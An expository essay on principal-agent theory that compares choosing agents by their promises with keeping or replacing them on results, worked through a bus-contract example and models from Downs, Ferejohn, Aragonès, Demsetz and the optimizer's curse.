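# Choosing agents by their promises or by their track record

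## Two ways to choose an agent

A town can choose a firm to run its buses in two ways. The council can invite bids, compare what the firms promise about fares, timetables and punctuality, and give the contract to the firm with the best offer. Or it can hire one firm for a year, then renew the contract or replace the firm depending on how it performed. Prospective selection means choosing among candidates by what they say they will do. Retrospective selection means keeping or replacing the current firm according to its results. The current firm is the incumbent, and any firm that could replace it is a challenger.

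Anyone who delegates a task faces a version of this choice. In economics, the principal is the person or body that delegates the task, and the agent is the one that does it. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (Fearon 2012, first printed in 1999), A is accountable to B when both understand that A must act on B's behalf and when B can punish or reward A for how A does it. Employees are accountable in this way to employers, chief executives to their boards, and politicians to voters. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei 2025) adds the example of patients who change health-care provider after bad service.

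Most of the theory is about elections, where the principal can do little besides appoint and dismiss the agent. Voters cannot pay a president a bonus for a good year. In his lecture notes *Political Economy*, Squintani states the restriction that the principal may dismiss or retain the agent but may not tie payments to performance. A real bus contract can contain fines and bonuses, but leaving them out is a useful simplification because it isolates how much a principal can achieve by appointing and dismissing alone.

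In practice, the two designs also mix. A council that plans to judge firms by results must still choose its first firm before it has seen any, and a sensible council comparing bids will call the last town each bidder served. In *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation*, Przeworski, Stokes and Manin (1999) call the prospective view of elections the "mandate" view and the retrospective one the "accountability" view, and they treat voting on both grounds at once as a further possibility.

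### What the council cannot see

Choosing an agent is difficult because the council cannot watch everything the firm does, or tell at a glance whether a firm is conscientious or careless. If it could do both, either way of choosing would work.

The council sees late buses and hears complaints, but it does not see whether the firm services its engines on schedule, trains its drivers properly or keeps a spare vehicle. Late buses may result from skimped maintenance, or from a hard winter and a burst water main on the high street, so a firm that skimps can always blame the weather. This is moral hazard, in which the agent can act against the principal's interest because the principal does not observe its action. *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) models the same problem in politics. The officeholder sees the circumstances before deciding how hard to work, while the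 voter experiences only the combined result of the circumstances and the work.

Firms also differ before they start work. Some, called good types, would keep their engines serviced even if nobody checked, while opportunists will do so only as long as it benefits them. Both will describe themselves as conscientious, so the council cannot tell them apart when it hires. Economists call this problem adverse selection. It covers differences in ability as well as motive, because a badly organised firm can try its hardest and still run late. Ferejohn deliberately excluded adverse selection by assuming that all candidates have the same preferences and abilities and that everyone knows it. His voter therefore has to police conduct but has no reason to look for a better candidate. Kartik and colleagues include both policing conduct and choosing between types in one model.

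An agent's promise can be a commitment or cheap talk. Suppose a firm writes in its bid that a bus will come every ten minutes. If it posts a bond that it will forfeit when the buses come every twenty, it has made a commitment, because it has bound itself now to something it may later prefer not to do. If the firm gave up nothing to make the promise and the council can do nothing when it turns out false, the promise is cheap talk. A single bid can contain both, such as a fare that the contract fixes and a promise of courteous drivers that nobody could enforce.

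Commitment is a problem for the council too. It may announce that it will dismiss any firm that has a bad year, but then prefer to keep the firm it knows when a bad year comes. Ferejohn allowed his voters only rules that they would still want to carry out when the time came, reasoning that officeholders would not believe any other threat. So choosing by results, like choosing by promises, requires one side to believe the other. In this case, the firm must believe that the council will carry out its threat.

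The yearly review can improve the buses in two ways. The first is discipline, the effort an agent makes because the principal could replace it. An opportunist may service its engines this year because it wants the contract next year. Political scientists often call this "sanctioning". The second is sorting, in which the council goes through a few bad firms and ends up with one that would have serviced its engines anyway. The literature usually calls this "selection", which is awkward because the word also describes choosing an agent in general. An observer at the bus stop could not tell the two apart, but improvement from discipline lasts only as long as the threat of replacement, whereas a good type keeps working after the council stops paying attention. The two can also interfere with each other, since an opportunist that behaves well under threat is harder to recognise as one.

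Bids can also sort good firms from opportunists, if the good firms write bids that opportunists would not want to copy. Whether bids discipline the winner depends on how far it has committed itself to keeping its promises.

### The bus town in numbers

Suppose that 30% of the firms that might run the buses are good types, which always work, and the rest are opportunists, which work only when it pays. A firm that works services the engines and trains the drivers, while one that shirks pockets the money. The council sees only whether each year goes well or badly. A year goes well with probability 0.8 if the firm works and 0.4 if it shirks.

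The council knows these figures but not which type of firm it has hired. If it dismisses the incumbent, it draws a new firm at random from the same pool, and that firm is again a good type with probability 0.3.

This is a small example of the model in Kartik and colleagues. They write $\pi_0$ for the share of good types, and the probability distribution of results depends on whether the agent works or shirks. An agent earns 1 for each period in place, less a cost $\kappa$ (between 0 and 1) if it works, and earns nothing once the principal has replaced it. An opportunist therefore weighs $\kappa$ today against the periods it might lose. Its choice depends on its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next period's payoff counts today. The bus firm example does not yet fix $\kappa$ or the discount factor, since both can reasonably differ between towns.

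The set-up makes two important assumptions. The first is that no result proves a firm shirked, because firms that work also have bad years, just less often. The second is that a firm's type never changes. The second is the more doubtful one for real bus companies, because they get new owners and managers, and their record may then describe people who have left.

### Downs, Key and the two questions

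The prospective side of the argument usually goes back to the economist Anthony Downs. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (Downs 1957), each citizen votes for the party that he expects to benefit him most in the coming term. A large body of theory grew from this idea, in which parties compete by making promises and voters compare them. Downs's own rational voter, however, knows that no party will do everything it says, and so "cannot merely compare platforms". He starts from what he received under the incumbent party in the term now ending, and subtracts what he thinks the opposition would have given him in the same term. In Downs's notation this is $U^A_t - E(U^B_t)$, where $A$ is the incumbent party, $B$ the opposition, $t$ the term now ending, $U$ the benefit to the voter and $E$ an expected value. The first quantity is a fact, and the second is a guess about circumstances the voter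 has lived through. He then corrects for trend, so that he does not keep penalising a government for early blunders if it has since improved. Downs's voter uses the record mainly as evidence about the future. Ferejohn (1993), in *The Spatial Model and Elections*, notes how much effort Downs spent on asking when competition by promises could work at all, and argues that platforms need not contain any information about what candidates will do in office.

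*The responsible electorate* (Key and Cummings, 1966), a short posthumous book by the Harvard political scientist V. O. Key, is the classic work on the retrospective side. It argues that voters are not fools, a thesis Key himself called "perverse and unorthodox" (Berns, 1966). Key granted that many people, the "standpatters", simply vote for their party again, but he was more interested in the "switchers". According to a summary by the economics site Econlib (2010), there are more switchers than one would think, they decide elections, and through them the electorate rewards success and punishes failure. Ferejohn also found in Key an argument about incentives, that an officeholder whom voters will judge by results has reason to be diligent and to use initiative when something unforeseen happens between elections. Likewise, if a bridge closes in March, a bus firm that expects a review in December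 has a reason to find a new route, even though no bid mentioned the bridge.

Downs and Key were both largely describing voters, and much of the later research is also about whether voters judge politicians by their promises or their track record, and how well they do it. In *Quality Control*, Hart and Matthews count the link between good times and re-election among the most widespread regularities in the study of political behaviour. They also report the doubts of Achen and Bartels, who think voters punish whoever is in office for droughts and global financial crises. Healy and Malhotra (2013) reviewed this literature in *Retrospective Voting Reconsidered* and took a position in between, concluding that voters sometimes give politicians useful incentives.

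Ferejohn asked instead how voters *ought* to behave if they want their representatives to pursue their interests. This is a question about design, and a council awarding a contract has to answer it too. How people ought to choose can differ from how they do choose. Voters may judge representatives on past results out of habit and gain little by it, if they are punishing them for the weather. A council may have chosen by bids for forty years when it would have done better to choose by results. Descriptive findings still matter for design, because a rule that would work for a perfect judge of performance may work badly for an actual council.

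### What counts as working better

The obvious test is how hard the agent works, which in the bus town means how often whichever firm holds the contract services its engines. The result can depend on the year. A firm in the last year of its last possible contract has nothing to lose from a bad review, so a design that gets good work out of it for nine years may fail in the tenth.

Who ends up holding the contract is a separate question from how hard they work. *Selection Rates and Bureaucratic Performance* studies US government agencies that keep a fixed percentage of each cohort of new staff after a first review. It evaluates that rule by whether it retains the people who care about the work and whether it makes everyone try harder in the meantime. Kartik and colleagues ask whether a point comes after which every officeholder works in every period. A design could pass that test and still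 give a town years of bad buses first, so a council that needs the school run to work this winter may reasonably prefer something faster and less perfect.

A council that judges firms by results as noisy as those in the bus town will sometimes dismiss a firm that worked but had bad luck, and sometimes renew one that shirked but was lucky. A council that judges by bids can end up hiring the firm that makes the boldest promises. Some mistakes are possible under both designs. Przeworski and colleagues give the example of a new government that finds its predecessor has hidden an empty treasury, and drops the policy it campaigned on. Voters who cannot see the books must decide whether to believe the explanation, and may punish a sensible change of course or forgive a broken promise. Replacing a firm also has drawbacks, even when it is the right decision. The council has to run a new tender, and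 passengers have to put up with drivers who do not know the routes. Kartik and colleagues include such drawbacks in their model and assume that they are small, which is probably more realistic for voters changing a mayor than for a town changing its whole bus fleet.

Finally, the two methods differ in how they treat a firm that has never run a bus service. A newcomer can compete immediately if the council chooses by bids, provided the council is willing to believe a firm without a record. If the council chooses by results, the newcomer has to wait until an incumbent fails. That may take a very long time if incumbents are merely mediocre, and meanwhile the town doesn't find out how much better the service could be. The availability of challengers also affects the incumbent's effort. In Ferejohn's model, challengers take no action, but the voter has leverage only because they can replace the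 incumbent, so the office has to be worth enough to attract them. A town with only one bus firm available will therefore gain very little from reviewing its performance, even every year.

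## The theory of choosing by promises

### If the winner had to keep its word

Suppose the bus town had a rule that forced every firm to do exactly what it wrote in its bid. Economists call such a bid a binding platform. Each firm's bid would then commit it to working or shirking for the length of the contract. An opportunist would rather shirk, but if it offers to shirk, it will lose to any firm that offers to work. Winning and working earns it $1-\kappa$ a year, which is less than the 1 it would get for shirking but more than the 0 it gets if it loses. So every firm offers to work, the council can pick any of them, and every year has a 0.8 chance of going well. The council never learns which type it has hired, but it doesn't need to because both types work.

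Much of the theory of elections assumes that candidates commit themselves before the vote. Klingelhöfer (2015), in *Lexicographic Voting*, calls models of this kind "pre-election politics". In the best-known result, two parties that want only to win compete for voters whose views range from left to right. Both parties promise what the median voter wants, because if either promised anything else, its rival could win a majority. Alesina, in his 1988 review *Macroeconomics and Politics*, calls the assumption that politicians care only about office fairly extreme, but also the most widely accepted.

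Even a perfectly binding platform only covers what is written in it. In Klingelhöfer's model, parties can bind themselves to a policy but not to how much public money they will take for themselves. Voters choose on policy first, but both parties offer the same policy, so voters can decide on past conduct. They keep the incumbent only if it took no more than $(1-\beta)R$, where $R$ is all the public money available in a term and $\beta$ is the parties' discount factor. An incumbent could take $R$ now and lose office for good, or take $(1-\beta)R$ every term, which is worth $(1-\beta)R/(1-\beta)=R$ in present value, so it is just willing to restrain itself. With $\beta=0.9$, voters lose a tenth of the budget each term. They lose more if the parties are unsure what the median voter wants, because the platforms then differ and voters can no longer decide on past conduct alone.

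### When promises are free

Now remove the rule, so that a bid is cheap talk, and consider a single contract with no renewal. Imagine that the council prefers firms that promise to service their engines. A good type will make the promise, since it means to service them anyway. An opportunist will make it too, because the words cost nothing and improve its chance of being hired, and once hired it will shirk just as it would have done if it had said nothing. Every firm therefore makes the same promise, and the council's estimate of the chance that it is dealing with a good type does not move:

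$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{promise})=\frac{0.3\times 1}{0.3\times 1+0.7\times 1}=0.3$$

The good firms cannot set themselves apart with a better message, because if a longer pledge or a warmer letter impressed the council, the opportunists would send the same one. Only a message that costs an opportunist more than it costs a good firm could separate them, and here all messages are free. The chance of a good year is therefore $0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.4=0.52$, the same as if the council chose a firm at random. Binding promises would have raised it by 0.28.

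Aragonès, Palfrey and Postlewaite (2006), in *Political Reputations and Campaign Promises*, make the same argument about a single election between candidates who care only about policy. A candidate would make any statement that improved his chances, whatever he intended to do, so voters have no reason to believe it. The winner then carries out the policy he likes best. Lee, Moretti and Butler, in *Credibility and Policy Convergence*, call this prediction complete divergence, meaning that competition does not pull the candidates towards the centre at all and voters only choose between the candidates' preferred policies.

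The argument assumes that every candidate wants to give the principal the same impression, which may not be true when voters have mixed views. *Partially Revealing Campaign Promises* presents a model in which free promises partly reveal a politician's policy preferences. Once in office, she keeps her promises because breaking them would reveal more about her preferences, and she needs some ambiguity to assemble a majority for re-election. It's hard to see how this could help a bus council, because all its members want serviced engines and no firm gains by hinting that it might not service them.

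Ferejohn also argued that platform models can leave incumbents with no reason to serve voters. In Kramer's dynamic version, the incumbent's platform is its present record, and a challenger can nearly always propose something that beats it if voters believe the challenger. An incumbent that expects to lose whatever it does might as well please itself while in office, and once voters notice this, they have no reason to believe the next challenger either. A council that switched every year to the most attractive bid would create the same problem, since the current firm would have no reason to service engines if it was sure to lose the contract anyway. Some reply that voters discipline promise-breakers, but Ferejohn objected that this does not resolve the problem until somebody specifies the mechanism.

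### Wanting to be believed next time

One such mechanism is repetition. If a firm will bid again, it may keep an inconvenient promise today so that the council believes it next time. Alberto Alesina's 1988 model of repeated elections, as Aragonès and colleagues describe it, relies on tacit cooperation between two parties with different aims, each moderating its policies when in office. This requires each party to care what its rival does in power, but a bus firm that has lost the contract probably doesn't much care how the winner runs the buses.

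In the model of Aragonès and colleagues, voters enforce promises instead. Policies lie on a line from $-1$ to $1$, with the median voter at 0. Before each election, one candidate's preferred policy is drawn at random from the left and the other's from the right, and everybody sees both. Each candidate may promise a policy closer to the centre than the one he prefers. Voters believe a candidate who has never broken a promise, provided that keeping this one would be in his interest. After his first breach, they always expect him to enact the policy he prefers, whatever he promises. This usually makes him less attractive, so voters can punish a breach without voting against their own interests.

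A candidate who promised to move a distance $d$ from his preferred policy gains $d$ by going back on his word. What he loses is the ability to win later elections by promising to move. The largest credible move depends on his discount factor $\delta$:

$$d(\delta)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \delta\le \tfrac12\\[4pt] \tfrac32\left(1-\sqrt{\dfrac{4-5\delta}{3\delta}}\right) & \text{if } \tfrac12\le\delta\le\tfrac34\\[4pt] 1 & \text{if } \delta\ge\tfrac34\end{cases}$$

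For a small move, being believed is worth about $d$ in each later election, and all later elections together are worth $\delta/(1-\delta)$ times that today. This covers the one-off gain from cheating only if $\delta$ is at least $\tfrac12$, which is the lower threshold. For a move of the full distance, being believed is worth only a third of $d$ per election, so $\delta/(1-\delta)$ must reach 3, which requires $\delta=\tfrac34$. Between these thresholds, voters believe promises only up to a certain size. At $\delta=0.6$, a candidate can credibly move about 0.38, and the average gap between the policy and what the median voter wants falls from 0.33 to about 0.22.

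Here $\delta$ reflects both a candidate's patience and his chance of standing again. A candidate who would discount next term at 0.9 but has only an even chance of running has a $\delta$ of 0.45, so voters should not believe any of his promises. Aragonès and colleagues conclude that fewer promises are credible when there are more candidates, because each has a smaller chance of winning in future and so gains less from a good reputation. This is a problem for anyone who favours tenders with many bidders. The pattern is more general than the exact thresholds, which rise to $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac45$ in a variant where the candidates' preferences stay fixed and the median voter moves.

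Patience alone does not guarantee any of this. The same game always has another equilibrium in which candidates promise at random and voters ignore the promises, so candidates gain nothing by keeping them. Promises are useful in the model mainly because they give voters a shared standard to hold the winner to. Voters could get the same policies without promises if they agreed on what to expect from each candidate. The model also has no hidden types, so promises do not tell voters what kind of candidate they are choosing.

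Alesina and Spear's 1987 model treats a party as overlapping generations of candidates, each with a limited time in politics. A politician near retirement has little reason to protect the party's reputation, while younger ones still need it. Alesina and Spear suggest transfers between the generations to reduce this conflict. A bus company has the same problem with a manager who leaves in June, and could hold back part of his bonus.

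The larger limit is that somebody has to see whether the agent kept the promise. Passengers can check "a bus every ten minutes" with a watch, but they cannot check "we will service the engines", and a bad year does not prove that the firm broke its word. Reputation also makes the council rely on the past, because it believes this year's promises based on how the firms kept their earlier ones. A newcomer has no such record, so the only reason to believe its promise is that it hopes to win future contracts.

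### If lying is unpleasant

Some people keep promises because they dislike breaking them, and laboratory experiments suggest that many would give up money to avoid a lie. Suppose an opportunist that breaks its word feels shame or discomfort equivalent to losing an amount $\ell$. It will keep a promise to work if $\ell$ is greater than $\kappa$, the cost of working. If that is true of half the opportunists in the bus town, 65% of firms will work once hired, and the chance of a good year rises from 0.52 to 0.66. The council still cannot tell the firms apart when it hires, because all of them make the promise. The improvement therefore comes entirely from discipline rather than sorting, and this discipline needs no review because it comes from the firm's own conscience.

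Lang and Schudy (2020), in *(Dis)honesty and the Value of Transparency for Campaign Promises*, found that checking on promises can do harm as well as good. In their model, an official divides a sum of money among a group of $n$ people that includes himself. Two candidates each promise to keep no more than some share, the group elects one, and the winner takes what he likes. Taking more than he promised makes him uncomfortable, and the discomfort grows faster the further he goes. He therefore overshoots his promise until the extra money is no longer worth the extra discomfort. Some candidates never overshoot, and others hardly mind doing so. Being seen to lie increases the discomfort. In their worked example, the average overshoot is 0.4 of the money when nobody can see it and about 0.2 when others can, leaving aside any concern about re-election.

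When the group can see whether officials keep their promises, it dismisses those who break them. But it believes a promise only if even the least honest candidate would keep it, and that candidate would keep it only if the official's share were large enough to make the office worth holding on to. Candidates therefore can't credibly promise to be very generous. With five people, a discount factor of 0.8 and a least honest candidate who hardly minds lying, the smallest share an official can credibly promise to take is about 31%, compared with 20% under an equal split, and the official takes that 31%.

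When nobody can see, dismissal no longer threatens anyone, and a different consideration drives the bidding. An honest candidate fears that his rival will win and take far more than he promised, so he is willing to promise a small share himself in order to keep the rival out. He will go down to the point where winning and keeping his word leaves him as well off as losing. If $\bar\gamma$ is the average overshoot, that point is

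$$\pi=\frac{1-\bar\gamma}{n}$$

Everyone promises this, but only the honest candidates keep their word, and the rest take more. If the average overshoot is 30 percentage points, candidates promise to keep 14% and take 44% on average. They would take 31% in full view, so visibility is better for the group. If the average overshoot is 10 points, they promise 18% and take 28%, which is less than they would take in full view. Visible promise-keeping helps most when candidates are patient or often dishonest. When most are honest, it can cost the group money, because the terms have to satisfy the worst candidate who might run.

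The result is real, but I would hesitate to base a tender on it. The council would have to know how honest its bidders are, which is roughly what it was trying to find out. Reluctance to lie is also a trait of individuals, and the person who signs a bid is often not the one who later decides to skip an engine service.

### Putting the promise in a contract

A council need not rely on a firm's conscience if it can enforce the firm's promises in court. In 1968 the economist Harold Demsetz proposed choosing firms this way for natural monopolies, services that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. Instead of regulating the monopolist's prices, the government would auction the right to serve, and the firm offering customers the best terms would win and have to honour them. A World Bank note traces the idea to Edwin Chadwick, who in the Victorian era distinguished competition "within the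 field" from competition "for the field". For example, a small town may be unable to support two bus firms, but twenty firms could still compete for the right to be the only one serving it.

With a complete contract, Demsetz's auction would bring back the binding platforms and the 0.8. The debate since then has been about how much of a promise can be written into a contract. Crocker and Masten (1996) trace many of the central ideas of transaction-cost economics, the study of the costs of making and enforcing agreements, to the regulatory debates of that period. In 1976, Oliver Williamson wrote the best-known reply to Demsetz. Nobody can list in advance everything that might happen to a bus service over fifteen years, so any real contract has gaps, and the firm and the council will have to fill them when the other bidders are no longer competing.

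One problem with long contracts is renegotiation. If fuel prices double or a new estate needs a route, the council has to bargain with the one firm already running the buses. A firm that foresees this can bid a fare it knows is too low and recover the difference later. *Revenue Based Auctions and Unbundling Infrastructure Franchises* reports two criticisms from Williamson's later work, that a franchise holder will skimp on maintenance if nobody can observe the condition of the assets, and that the parties will rewrite the contract at the public's expense. Competition on fares may make the skimping worse, because a lower fare leaves the winner less money for maintenance.

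The council could instead sign short contracts and hold a new auction every year or two, so that fewer unexpected things happen during each contract. But by the time of the next auction, the incumbent owns the depot and knows the routes. A rival has to buy or replace the buses, and the two companies will disagree about what a used bus is worth, especially if only the incumbent knows how well its engine has been maintained. If the incumbent expects a poor price for well-kept buses, it has another reason to stop servicing them near the end of the contract. Even if many companies enter the renewal auction, the incumbent may be the only serious bidder.

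How serious Williamson's objections are depends on the service. *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* notes that he illustrated them with the troubles of a cable television franchise in Oakland, California. The paper examines a thirty-year contract to run and renew the London Underground's electricity network, where those troubles did not appear, and concludes that bidding was feasible and advantageous. *Revenue Based Auctions* attributes much of the difficulty with temporary franchises to the standard practice of fixing their length in advance. So a better contract can reduce the risks Williamson described, and his objections do not rule out auctions altogether.

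Courts cannot enforce some promises even when everyone can see whether the firm has kept them. The whole town may know that the drivers are rude, but a lawyer would struggle to prove that they are ruder than the contract allows, so the town needs some way other than a lawsuit to act on what it has seen. Economists call such quality observable but not verifiable. Neeman and Orosel study repeated franchise bidding under this condition, with a licence that the holder keeps until somebody else wins it in a competitive auction.

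### Why the best-looking bid disappoints

Even if every bidder were honest, the council should expect the winner to do worse than its bid. Suppose ten firms would all run 80% of their buses on time. Each forecasts its own punctuality, with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The council picks the highest forecast, which will be about 87.7% on average, but gets 80%. Because the firms are equally punctual, the highest forecast comes from the firm that overestimated itself the most.

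Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. If the candidates are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the winner is overrated on average by 0.56 with two candidates, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. Inviting more bids therefore makes the best bid look better even when the new firms are no better than the existing ones, though each extra bid has a smaller effect than the one before.

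Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that the winner's estimate is never too low on average, whatever the candidates' true values. Call the chosen candidate $c$ and the truly best one $b$, and write $\tilde v$ for an estimate and $v$ for a true value. The chosen candidate has the highest estimate, so $\tilde v_c\ge\tilde v_b$, and it cannot be truly better than the best, so $v_c\le v_b$. Hence

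$$\tilde v_c-v_c\;\ge\;\tilde v_b-v_b$$

The right-hand side is the error in one fixed candidate's estimate, which averages zero if the estimates are unbiased. So the left-hand side, the council's disappointment, averages zero or more.

Ten equal firms are the worst case. If the firms differ, the highest forecast more often belongs to the best firm and the disappointment shrinks, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) gave new figures for three candidates whose true values are evenly spaced. With gaps of one standard deviation, the winner is overrated by 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the original paper, and the council picks the best candidate 73% of the time. With gaps of two, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. Shared errors also reduce the effect. If all ten firms rely on the same optimistic traffic forecast, they will all be wrong,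 but that error won't help any one firm win.

The remedy is to discount each forecast before comparing them. Suppose the council knows from other towns that firms average $\mu$ on punctuality, that their true quality varies with standard deviation $\tau$, and that forecasts have errors of standard deviation $\sigma$. If both are normally distributed, its best guess about a firm that forecasts $x$ is

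$$\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-\mu)$$

With $\mu=80$ and $\tau=\sigma=5$, a forecast of 88 becomes 84. When all forecasts are equally reliable, the discount doesn't change their order and only gives the council a more realistic expectation. It can change the winner when some forecasts are more reliable than others. Suppose one firm forecasts 88 with an error of 10 and another 86 with an error of 2.5. The discounted forecasts are 81.6 and 84.8, so the council should hire the second firm. Choosing by discounted forecasts removes the curse on average, provided the council's assumptions about firms in general are right. Ben-Haim asks where those assumptions are supposed to come from. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one published a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which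 can estimate the general pattern from the candidates themselves. This estimate is more reliable with forty bids than with three.

The firm that offers the lowest fare is disproportionately likely to have underestimated its costs, and a contract that holds it to that fare does not lower them. Some of the renegotiation that Williamson worried about could therefore happen even if the firm bid honestly. The council would find it hard to tell a firm that made a mistake from one that planned to ask for more money later, since both would present the same accounts and make the same request.

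The discount fails against deliberate exaggeration because the firms can respond to it. Suppose the council halves the distance between each forecast and 80. A firm that expects to manage 84 can claim 88 so that the discount brings it back to 84, but a firm that expects to manage 70 can claim 88 too. If all firms inflated their claims by the same known amount, the council could subtract it. But the bolder liars inflate more, so a uniform discount leaves them in front and pushes the honest firms further down. A harsher discount encourages bigger claims, and if exaggeration carries no penalty, firms can keep raising their claims until they all promise the most that anyone could believe. At that point the claims no longer vary with quality, so the council should give them zero weight, and its chance of hiring a good type is back to 30%.

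## The theory of keeping or replacing an agent on results

Once bids are uninformative, the council can ignore them and judge each firm by how well it runs the buses. To see how much the threat of dismissal can achieve alone, suppose that all firms are equally able opportunists. Replacing one with another then doesn't change the kind of firm the town has, so any improvement must come from the threat of dismissal. Economists call this case pure moral hazard. The council has to decide how good a year's results must be for it to renew a firm's contract.

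*The Control of Politicians* (Barro, 1973) models a politician who profits personally from public overspending, for instance through favours from contractors. Voters refuse to re-elect him if spending exceeds a limit they choose. If the limit is too low, he will take as much as he can now and accept defeat, so they choose the lowest limit at which he still prefers to restrain himself and stay in office. If his salary only matches what he could earn elsewhere, voters must let him keep a fraction $1-e^{-r\tau}$ of the most he could take, where $\tau$ is the number of years between elections and $r$ is his yearly discount rate. If $r$ is 5%, he keeps 18% with four-year terms and 10% with two-year terms. More frequent elections therefore help voters, and in this model continuous elections would be best if elections cost nothing.

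In Barro's model, voters can see how much the politician spends. The bus council has a harder problem because it never sees the maintenance it pays for.

### Setting the standard

Each year in Ferejohn's 1986 model begins with conditions that only the agent sees. For the bus firm, these are represented by a number $\theta$, which is high in a mild winter and low in a hard one. The firm then chooses an effort $a$, which costs it $\phi(a)$, and the council sees only the product $a\theta$. Under a cut-off rule, the council keeps the firm if $a\theta\ge K$ and replaces it otherwise. The firm earns $W-\phi(a)$ for each year in place, and in the simplest version a dismissed firm never returns.

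The firm has no reason to beat the standard, because a better result earns it nothing extra. It either makes exactly the effort that the standard requires, $K/\theta$, or makes none. Let $V$ be the value of starting next year with the contract, and $\delta$ the discount factor. Meeting the standard brings the firm $W-\phi(K/\theta)+\delta V$, while giving up brings it $W$. It therefore meets the standard when

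$$\phi\!\left(\frac{K}{\theta}\right)\le\delta V,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \theta\ge\theta^*=\frac{K}{\phi^{-1}(\delta V)}$$

In years worse than $\theta^*$, keeping the contract would take more effort than it is worth, so the firm makes no effort and loses it. The firm works hardest when conditions are just good enough to make the effort worthwhile, and it makes little effort in the best years.

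A higher standard gets more out of the firm in the years when it tries, but the firm tries in fewer years. To put numbers on this, let $\theta$ be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, let each unit of effort cost 1, and set $W=1$ and $\delta=0.9$. If the standard is the same every year, the formulas become

$$V=\frac{1}{1-\delta\,(1-\theta^*+\theta^*\ln\theta^*)},\qquad K=\delta\theta^*V$$

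and the average result is $K(1-\theta^*)$, the standard multiplied by the chance that the firm meets it.

| Standard $K$ | How often the firm meets it | Average result per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 98% | 0.10 |
| 0.43 | 64% | 0.27 |
| 0.52 | 50% | 0.26 |
| 0.80 | 12% | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | never | 0 |

With a standard of 0.10, the firm nearly always keeps its contract and the town gets very little for it. With a standard of 0.90, the firm never tries, because meeting the standard would cost it 0.9 even in the best possible year, and the only gain would be next year's contract, which is worth 1 then and 0.9 today. A council that responded to bad service by setting a standard this high would get worse service.

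Ferejohn concluded that the council should set the same standard every year, at the level where a small increase would lose as much through failed years as it gained in the others. In this example his solution is

$$K=\frac{\delta W}{2-\delta(1-\ln 2)}=\frac{0.9}{1.724}\approx0.52$$

and the firm meets it half the time. But the table shows that a standard of 0.43 produces a slightly better average result, so 0.52 cannot be the best the council can do.

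### Why the standard should fall

Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control: a comment*, found the mistake almost forty years after the original paper. Ferejohn had chosen each year's standard as if it affected effort only in that year. But a tougher standard in year five makes the contract less valuable to hold that year. The firm then has less reason to keep the contract in years one to four, so it gives up more easily in those years too.

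Suppose the council starts from 0.52 and lowers the standard for year five a little. It loses almost nothing in year five, because the firm meets the easier standard more often, and it gets more effort from the firm in the four years before. Lowering the standard for year ten raises effort in nine earlier years, so later standards should be lower still. The first year has no earlier years to improve, and the firm already expects leniency later, so the council can begin by asking for more than 0.52.

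Gieczewski and Li solve this example exactly. Number the years from 0, and let $\theta^*_t$ be the worst conditions in which the firm still works in year $t$. Starting from $A_0=0$, the best values satisfy

$$1-2\theta^*_t+A_t\ln\theta^*_t=0,\qquad A_{t+1}=(1-\theta^*_t)A_t+(\theta^*_t)^2$$

where $A_t$ measures how strongly the terms in year $t$ affect effort in the years before it. The first equation gives $\theta^*_0=0.5$, and the later values fall towards 0.318. The matching standards are 0.59, 0.47, 0.42 and 0.41 in the first four years, and they approach

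$$K_\infty=\frac{\delta\theta^*_\infty W}{1-\delta\theta^*_\infty}=\frac{0.286}{0.714}\approx0.40$$

The firm meets the standard 50% of the time in the first year, 62% in the second and 66% in the third, and the figure later rises to about 68%.

The council's total result over all years, with later years discounted, is 2.78 with the falling standards and 2.61 with a constant standard of 0.52. The falling standards give a better average result in every year, including the lenient ones. But most of the improvement comes from being less strict in general. A constant standard of 0.43 achieves about four fifths of the gain, with a total of 2.75, so a council that wants one simple rule loses very little.

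The standard in this solution depends on the year, not on how long a firm has served. A firm that takes over in the tenth year immediately faces the standard of 0.40, as the old firm would have.

Falling standards also require the council to keep its word. By year five it has already received the effort that the promise of leniency encouraged, and it would like to tighten the terms again. Gieczewski and Li show that Ferejohn's standard of 0.52 every year is best for a principal that can commit to a standard for the coming year but no further ahead. The council therefore gains the extra 6% only if firms trust it to keep to the terms it promised.

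### Why firms believe the threat

After a bad year, the council has to decide whether to carry out its threat. Dismissing the firm will not undo the late buses. The replacement is identical, so the council can expect the same service from it. Future firms will also behave the same way whatever the council does now, because in this model their choices depend only on the standard. The council is therefore indifferent between keeping the firm and replacing it, and may as well do what it said it would. Gieczewski and Li point out that this makes any sequence of standards credible, even a very foolish one.

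The council's indifference is a fragile reason to believe its threat to replace the firm. If a new tender costs the council even a little, it will prefer to keep the firm after a bad year. The firm can work this out, so it stops servicing the engines. The council also stops being indifferent if firms differ in quality, because it will want to keep whichever firm looks better, regardless of the standard it announced.

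The council can still make its threat of dismissal believable despite a small switching cost if it has a reputation to lose. Suppose all firms would treat one act of leniency as proof that the council never dismisses anyone. Sparing a single firm would then ruin the service for years, so the council would do better to pay for a tender. But firms would have to agree on what counts as leniency, and a council that spares a firm after a flood will say the flood justified an exception.

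### What the firm has to lose

In this model, the firm makes an effort only to keep the contract, so the council can ask for more when the contract is worth more. Gieczewski and Li show that, when the cost of effort is proportional to effort, the council's best total is exactly proportional to $W$, so doubling the value of the contract doubles what the town can get. The town may have to fund that increase itself through a higher fee. Barro similarly concluded that voters will generally want to pay politicians more than the minimum that would attract candidates, because a politician who earns no more in office than outside it has nothing to fear from losing.

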